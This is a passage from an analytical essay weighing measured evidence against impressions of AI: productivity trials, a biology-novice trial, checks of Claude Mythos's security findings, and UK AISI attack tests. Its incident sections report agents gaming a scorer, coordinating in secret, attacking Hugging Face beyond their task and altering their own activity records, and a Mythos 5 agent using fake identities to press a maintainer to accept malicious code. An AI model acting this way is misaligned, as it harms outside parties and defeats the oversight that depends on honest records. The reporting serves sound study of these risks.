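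## Experiments that compare users' impressions with measured results

Even someone who tests AI carefully on his own work can only guess how long a job would have taken without it. Experimenters can measure how long work takes both with and without AI, and when they have also asked people for their impressions, those impressions have sometimes differed widely from the measurements.

### A coin toss for each task

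Becker, Rush and colleagues at the nonprofit METR ran the best-known experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, so they knew the code very well.

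Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task, so programmers couldn't use it only for the tasks that suited it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

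The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A task that needed 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, while the programmer would have believed it took about 80. The margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the saving the programmers believed they had made. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent, although the researchers had offered to pay them more for accurate answers.

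The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. They misjudged only how AI affected those times. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the error. They found better evidence that the programmers knew their projects too well to need much help, that AI performed poorly on such large bodies of code, and that its output was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

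The trial did not show that AI slows programmers down in general, as Becker and colleagues cautioned. A year earlier, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. The tools in both trials are now long out of date. The more lasting result of Becker and colleagues' trial is that experienced people could use AI for many hours and still be wrong about whether it was saving them time.

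A sceptic could toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each of his own tasks, but he would need many tasks. The programmers' 246 tasks gave a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. If his times varied as much as theirs did, 20 tasks would give him a margin of about 65 points, so he could detect only an enormous effect.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) reported in February, covered more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut the time spent on tasks by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both margins of error included zero, and METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved.

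The coin toss had stopped working as intended because many programmers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

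Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would save 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four, for an average saving of 27 per cent. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 per cent.

This argument relies on programmers' judgement of which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gave reason to distrust. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's independent analysis of METR's data, provides a partial check. It estimates a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks for which programmers had predicted a substantial saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative by then, and METR is probably right that the missing tasks would have raised the average, though by an unknown amount.

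Some programmers also ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and could not say how long each task had taken. METR is therefore considering shorter experiments with better pay, assigned tasks, and trials in which each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it.

METR has also tried a cheaper method. It gave a language model 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026 and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. By these estimates, the work went between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. But the figures rely on a model's guess instead of a person's, and they cover only work that the staff had chosen to give to AI. If AI does a third of someone's job ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 1.4 times as fast.

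### Why speed, output and value differ

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers could be accurate, because people do different things when they have AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive display of her data, which would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to her project. Suppose she spends four days on her main work, which AI doesn't help, and one day on a display that would have taken her ten by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 14 days instead of five, so she is 2.8 times as fast. But if the display is worth only a day and a half of her ordinary work, her week's work is worth only 10 per cent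 more than a week's work without AI.

The survey answers may also be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that they knew about the first trial and adjusted their answers to be more realistic, although they may have overcorrected.

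Company records don't depend on users' memory, but researchers still have to choose what to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. By April 2026, the number per engineer had risen to 2.31 times its level in early 2025. The researchers mainly counted all submitted pull requests, accepted or not. Those rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer, or 2.09 times.

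Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for company-wide trends by including coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate the gain because it grows with use. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. The gain was also much smaller in older code, which is consistent with METR's first trial.

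The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and AI tools took over much of the checking. For every 100 changes before, about 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were about 310 changes for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review.

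The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a harmful flaw can go unnoticed for a long time, especially when fewer people are looking. He and colleagues also tested whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical change had grown larger instead. They add that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

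Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring value by following software from the first line of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their results cover commits, which are sets of changes that a programmer saves together, and releases, which are finished versions for people to use.

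| Stage of work | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with agents that work alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, all the tools, including agents that work alone, increased commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. That comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because agents that work alone cannot release software directly and the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, still several times the increase in releases.

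Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links. People still have to test, review and release the software, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that one input cannot replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model has a single stage, in which code and human work count equally and both start at 1:

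output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26 per cent.

The study also covered four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown on most since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown on any. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need more time to find users. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves, and it is not a randomized trial, so developers who adopt AI may differ from those they were matched with. The gap between code and releases may also narrow. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that companies still organize programming as they did before AI and could move people to the stages that slow down the rest.

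These results help interpret Anthropic's claim that its typical engineer ships eight times as much code as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that such an increase would make a researcher more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. The GitHub figures make it doubtful that the new code is as good and concise, since lines of code grew far more than anything else. Anthropic itself also found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

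A user who sees a lot of AI-written code but few better products may reasonably think the companies exaggerate AI's benefits, but that reasoning doesn't apply to every warning. A criminal who uses AI to write code for a cyberattack doesn't need a colleague's approval or satisfied customers, so he would avoid some of the bottlenecks that limit useful software. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would face other bottlenecks, because much of the work is manual.

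### Novices in a biology laboratory

The warning that chatbots could help untrained people do dangerous biology is one of the few that researchers can test with ordinary users. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus.

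Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the order.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect and a lower chance of success. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is better evidence of a modest benefit than the final results alone, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is less convincing than a planned one.

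The trial is strong evidence against any warning that a chatbot in mid-2025 could guide most untrained people through such work, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed even without the filters. It is also evidence against expert opinion, because specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey had predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI would succeed and 12 per cent of those without it.

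The trial is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI gives novices some help. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The chance of detecting nothing was therefore 64 per cent if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent if it made no difference. The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.5, so someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely would now put the probability of no effect at 60 per cent. If the alternative is that AI tripled the odds, the figure is 78 per cent.

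The trial also gives little evidence about stronger models or more capable people. AI companies have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice more wrong answers. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attempt would be harder. They caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

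One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. The funding is slight evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere, because companies that wanted only to spread fear would have had little reason to pay for a test that could embarrass them. It is only slight evidence because a company might also welcome a finding that its product does not help people make weapons.

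Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The groups worked in separate rooms, so participants struggling with AI's wrong answers could not see that those without AI were, on average, slightly further behind. The AI users' disappointment may have been partly a sensible correction of high hopes, but it was a poor guide to whether AI was giving them an advantage.

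Users can overrate or underrate AI's help, so listeners can't correct for the error by always discounting what users say. The programmers in METR's first trial felt helped when AI was slowing them down, and the novices lost confidence in AI that was probably helping them a little. A user's enthusiasm or disappointment therefore can't confirm or refute a warning without measurements to compare it with.

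## Outside tests and investigations of 2026

During 2026, people outside the AI companies checked several of the companies' warnings. Programmers judged bug reports about software they had written, a British government institute had models attack simulated networks, and investigators read the records of AI agents that had broken into a real company. Much of this checking concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic withheld from general release in April.

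### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, many of them critical, affecting every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), describes some examples. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working attack the next morning.

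An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, built exploits for known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that they ran this test without Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the browser. Most of those exploits would therefore have needed further steps to take over a real user's computer. The researchers say that Mythos Preview got past a browser's sandbox in another case, but they withheld the details.

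Outsiders could check little of this in April. Developers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped criminals. Anthropic therefore had a legitimate reason to withhold the details, which makes its silence weaker evidence that it had nothing to show. It also published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so that it could later prove it had them at the time, though Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint proves nothing about what a document contains.

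Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this that the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws, if the agreement held for the rest. But the agreement figure does not show how many of all the model's suspected flaws were mistaken, which would require a false-positive rate. The reviewers probably also saw an unusually good selection, because Anthropic filters the findings first and sends the most severe ones to reviewers.

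Even a false-positive rate can mislead readers who don't know what counts as a true positive. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had earlier produced 112 reports about Firefox, all of them true positives. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, only 22 of the 112 were security flaws. Both can be accurate, since a report can describe a real defect that attackers couldn't exploit.

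### What the maintainers found

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided the best support for Anthropic's claims. Version 150 of the browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Schneier (2026) called that number extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, with more than 100 people contributing code. Mozilla may have wanted to be polite about Anthropic, its partner, but it also published a sample of the bug reports for others to examine.

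Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if normal browsing could trigger it and the resulting crash looks like one an attacker might be able to use. It doesn't usually build the attack to confirm this. One such bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker has to get through several layers of defence. AI models tried repeatedly to get past one of those layers and failed. Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the rise, because Mozilla had also become much better at directing the models and filtering their output. AI's advantage was finding so many bugs so quickly. The Next Web quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of them.

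The developers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, were much less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, signed a contract for access to Mythos but never got it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, he wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

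In November, Stenberg reported on a second scan in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. OSS-Scanner is a free Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and it had reported 45 in curl. The curl team, which had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, confirmed five, all of low severity. One rejected report suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses.

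| Scan | Reports | Real defects | Security flaws | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, from February | 112 | 112 | 22 | 14 |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | Not given | At least 271 | 271 | 180 |
| Mythos Preview on curl, May | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November | 45 | 41 | 5 | 0 |

The curl rows cover only the reports that claimed a vulnerability. In November, 91 per cent of those reports described something worth fixing and 11 per cent described a vulnerability. The curl team agreed exactly with Anthropic's severity rating for only four of the 45 reports, whereas Anthropic reported 89 per cent exact agreement in April. If "no vulnerability" counts as the level below "low", every rating was still within one level of the team's. The similar figure from April, 98 per cent within one level, is therefore weaker evidence of accurate ratings than it seems.

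The results for Firefox and curl differ partly because other AI tools had already examined curl. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that they had removed the easier bugs before Mythos arrived. His experience is good evidence that Mythos added little to what other AI tools could find in curl, but not that AI adds little to older methods. He says that AI tools are significantly better than traditional ones at finding flaws, and that almost anyone can now use them to do so. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its whole history by May 2026, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81 in that year alone.

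### Whether cheaper models found the same flaws

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested whether Mythos was needed to find the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company showed eight small or cheap models the faulty section of code from FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The older OpenBSD flaw was harder. One cheap model worked it out fully, while another labeled the code secure.

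According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sceptics including Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited this result. The post objects that AISLE gave the models a lot of help. Finding a flaw in a section of code chosen because it contains one is far easier than searching an entire operating system. Fort also says the test does not show that these models could discover the flaw and build an attack by themselves.

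A reader then suggested showing the models the corrected code. AISLE gave six of them each version three times. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 trials and the corrected code in 12 of 18, so a warning was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present. If one section of code in a thousand had a serious flaw and the models flagged the rest as often as they flagged the corrected code, they would raise about 670 false alarms for every real flaw. That estimate is probably too high, since corrected code looks more like faulty code than most other code does, but it shows why spotting a flaw in a prepared sample is not enough.

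AISLE later built a simple scanner to search whole programs without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* claims that the scanner, using small models, repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, as well as new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE competes with Anthropic in this field and would like customers to believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Still, the maintainers' confirmations, together with Stenberg's experience, make it doubtful that Mythos was uniquely good at finding flaws.

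These results count against the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but not against the broader warning about cyberattacks. If models that anyone can download can find the same flaws, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic implied, and more criminals are able to find those flaws.

### From a flaw to a complete attack

Security professionals also object that attackers seldom need unknown flaws. Many organizations are slow to install fixes, so criminals can break in through flaws that have been public for months. Anthropic's researchers largely agree. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write that already public flaws cause a large fraction of real-world harm and are in some ways more dangerous than unknown ones, because the fix helps an attacker locate the flaw.

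This makes the thousands of unknown flaws cited in Anthropic's announcement less important than they first appear, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also built working attacks from published flaws without human help, a job that had taken skilled researchers days or weeks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

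The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked that ability independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which an intruder must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

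UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed more than 85 per cent of the easier, apprentice-level tasks, about the same as several other leading models. It stood out only on the long attack, so a tester who tried it on short, separate tasks could have concluded, like Stenberg, that it was much like its rivals.

AISI's simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The earlier argument that an attacker can tolerate failures depends heavily on the lack of defenders. At a 30 per cent success rate, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, but only if failures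 have no consequences, and in a real network the first one might alert the defenders.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few for an exact comparison. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18 per cent of the time. But it also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it probably had improved.

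The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI also shortened its estimate of how long such abilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

AISI sells no AI and tested the ability that most concerned Anthropic, so its results are the best reason to believe the April warning. They also help answer the charge of criti-hype. Anthropic probably overstated how far Mythos surpassed other models at finding flaws, and its count of critical flaws is still an extrapolation. But AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out long attacks, at least against networks that nobody was defending.

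### The Hugging Face break-in

Capability tests show what a model can do when asked, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. METR sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

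OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and return a hidden code as proof. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Most of the agents in the test were not involved.

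Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited, which the designers of ExploitGym had not realized. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct codes anyway. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes and disqualify them for cheating. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack on a real company was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected.

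The agents also coordinated. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents divided those assignments further. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. They also tried to alter the records of their own activity, and succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated.

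The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to cover, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited how much of the agents' original reasoning they could quote. Apart from that, they say, the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report.

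A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a repost on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators with the powers of those who examine air crashes. The complaint is reasonable, since OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and could remove parts of what they wrote. That control gave OpenAI opportunities to make the incident look better, which is a reason to suspect that the report leaves out something embarrassing. It doesn't suggest that the investigators exaggerated the attack to advertise OpenAI's agents.

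### The institute's own incident

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents in an AISI cyber exercise took actions against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July, and that agents took such actions in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

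In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It invented identities and pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code. A bystander publicly warned of the danger, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm. Its security staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

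The count of 19 makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions. The Hacker News also warns against using the figures of 17 and 2 to compare the two companies, since AISI had not shown that it tested their models under matching conditions. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate of about one in five. That figure is more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it.

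Newer models did better when Anthropic and AISI examined the behaviour again, but the two disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and the models' awareness of being tested as the possible explanations. The problem may be on its way to being solved if training explains the improvement, but if the models behave well only because they recognize a test, good results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere, and later tests will look more reassuring than they should.

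### Which sceptical readings survive

Sceptics offer several less alarming explanations of the two incidents, and the investigators' findings support some of them.

The first is that the tests were badly set up. The investigators confirm that, in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. AISI gave its agents open internet access to make the exercise realistic, a practice it has since ended. Better precautions would probably have prevented both incidents. But while the mistakes explain how the agents could reach real targets, they don't explain why the agents attacked them or mean that they had permission to. Companies also make mistakes when they use agents for ordinary work, so a system that behaves acceptably only when nobody has made a mistake is not very safe.

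Sceptics also point out that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It did so to measure the models' full abilities. The incident therefore provides little evidence about what an ordinary subscriber's chatbot will do, and more about what could happen if criminals obtained a model without filters or a company removed them for its own research. However, the filters mainly stop people from using a model for attacks, and a model that respected the limits of its task would have left strangers alone without them.

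Some reports described the incidents as escapes, which is wrong for AISI's test. According to The Hacker News, nothing got out of the institute's sandbox and the agents never tried to get out. The word is more accurate for the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents overcame the separation that OpenAI had intended. They did so through an ordinary weakness in how OpenAI had set up shared software, which any competent intruder might have used. Sceptics are right to call this a security failure, although the intruders were OpenAI's own agents.

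Both investigations also support sceptics who reject talk of rebellious machines. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score. The Mythos 5 agent at AISI mistook two unconnected developers for part of its exercise because of coincidental matches. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the outside world was probably real, but it still treated the developers as legitimate targets. Neither case suggests that the agents hated people or wanted power for its own sake.

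However, people who warn about loss of control don't base their argument on such motives. They usually worry that a system will pursue the goal it was given by means nobody wanted, as the Hugging Face agents did. The incident therefore comes close to proving a limited warning, that capable agents sometimes take harmful actions nobody authorized, and it also shows that such actions can have a mundane explanation.

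### From unauthorized action to extinction

Neither incident tested whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to keep running. AISI ended its runs soon after the alert, and the activity around Hugging Face faded after many of the agents' runs ended. A bystander and a maintainer who read the code defeated the most serious attempt in AISI's test. To cause human extinction, AI systems would need a way to kill everyone, and people would have to be unable to switch them off. The investigators found evidence of neither.

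Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and says it might be the last one. The agents' attempts to alter their own records give her concern some support. Investigators could reconstruct this attack because most of the records were intact, and more capable agents might leave less evidence. But the investigation can't confirm this forecast about future systems.

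How much the Hugging Face attack should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely such an attack was anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident of this kind by 2026 had an 80 per cent chance if AI will eventually cause extinction, and a 50 per cent chance if it won't, because careless testing of powerful tools leads to break-ins either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent should raise it to about 15 per cent, and the median superforecaster in 2022, who put it at 0.38 per cent, should raise it to about 0.6 per cent. They would still disagree almost as much as before.

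## Surveys of whom the public believes

Few people will read the investigators' report on Hugging Face or check a bug in curl. Most hear the warnings through the news, and polls show how credible the warnings sound to people without special knowledge, not whether they are true. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cautions against treating majority opinion as a good guide to reality on this question.

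### Two polls from September 2026

A poll for Politico came closest to asking whether the companies mean what they say. Public First, a London research firm (not the American political group of the same name that Anthropic funds), surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Coxon had resigned the week before, and Amodei had just called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

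Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, and that only 26 per cent thought AI leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. He concludes that people who doubt the industry's sincerity are a loud minority.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the figure. Landymore's article doesn't give the question's wording or the other answers, and the remaining 74 per cent may not all have thought the leaders were sincere. When Public First asked about pausing AI development, 22 per cent didn't know. If the same share were undecided about the leaders' motives, only about half the public rejected the idea of a stunt. Some of that half may have thought the leaders wanted favourable laws rather than customers. A respondent who thought the warnings were both honest and good publicity may have had no suitable answer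 to choose.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none.

These two majorities must overlap. At most 27 per cent of respondents were not concerned, and 74 per cent distrusted the leaders, so at least 47 per cent shared the concern and distrusted the executives best known for voicing it.

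### Distrusting the speaker and sharing the fear

People can hold both views because trust covers conduct as well as honesty. A patient may believe a surgeon who says an operation is dangerous and still not want that surgeon to perform it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers to open questions, recorded by 1,087 American adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026. One question quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether respondents trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he was warning about.

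Distrust of AI companies can also make people more afraid of AI, if they think it is safe only when developed carefully and the companies seem careless. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a May survey in which large majorities thought companies promoted AI to gain power for themselves and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought they did so to advance science or make tasks simpler.

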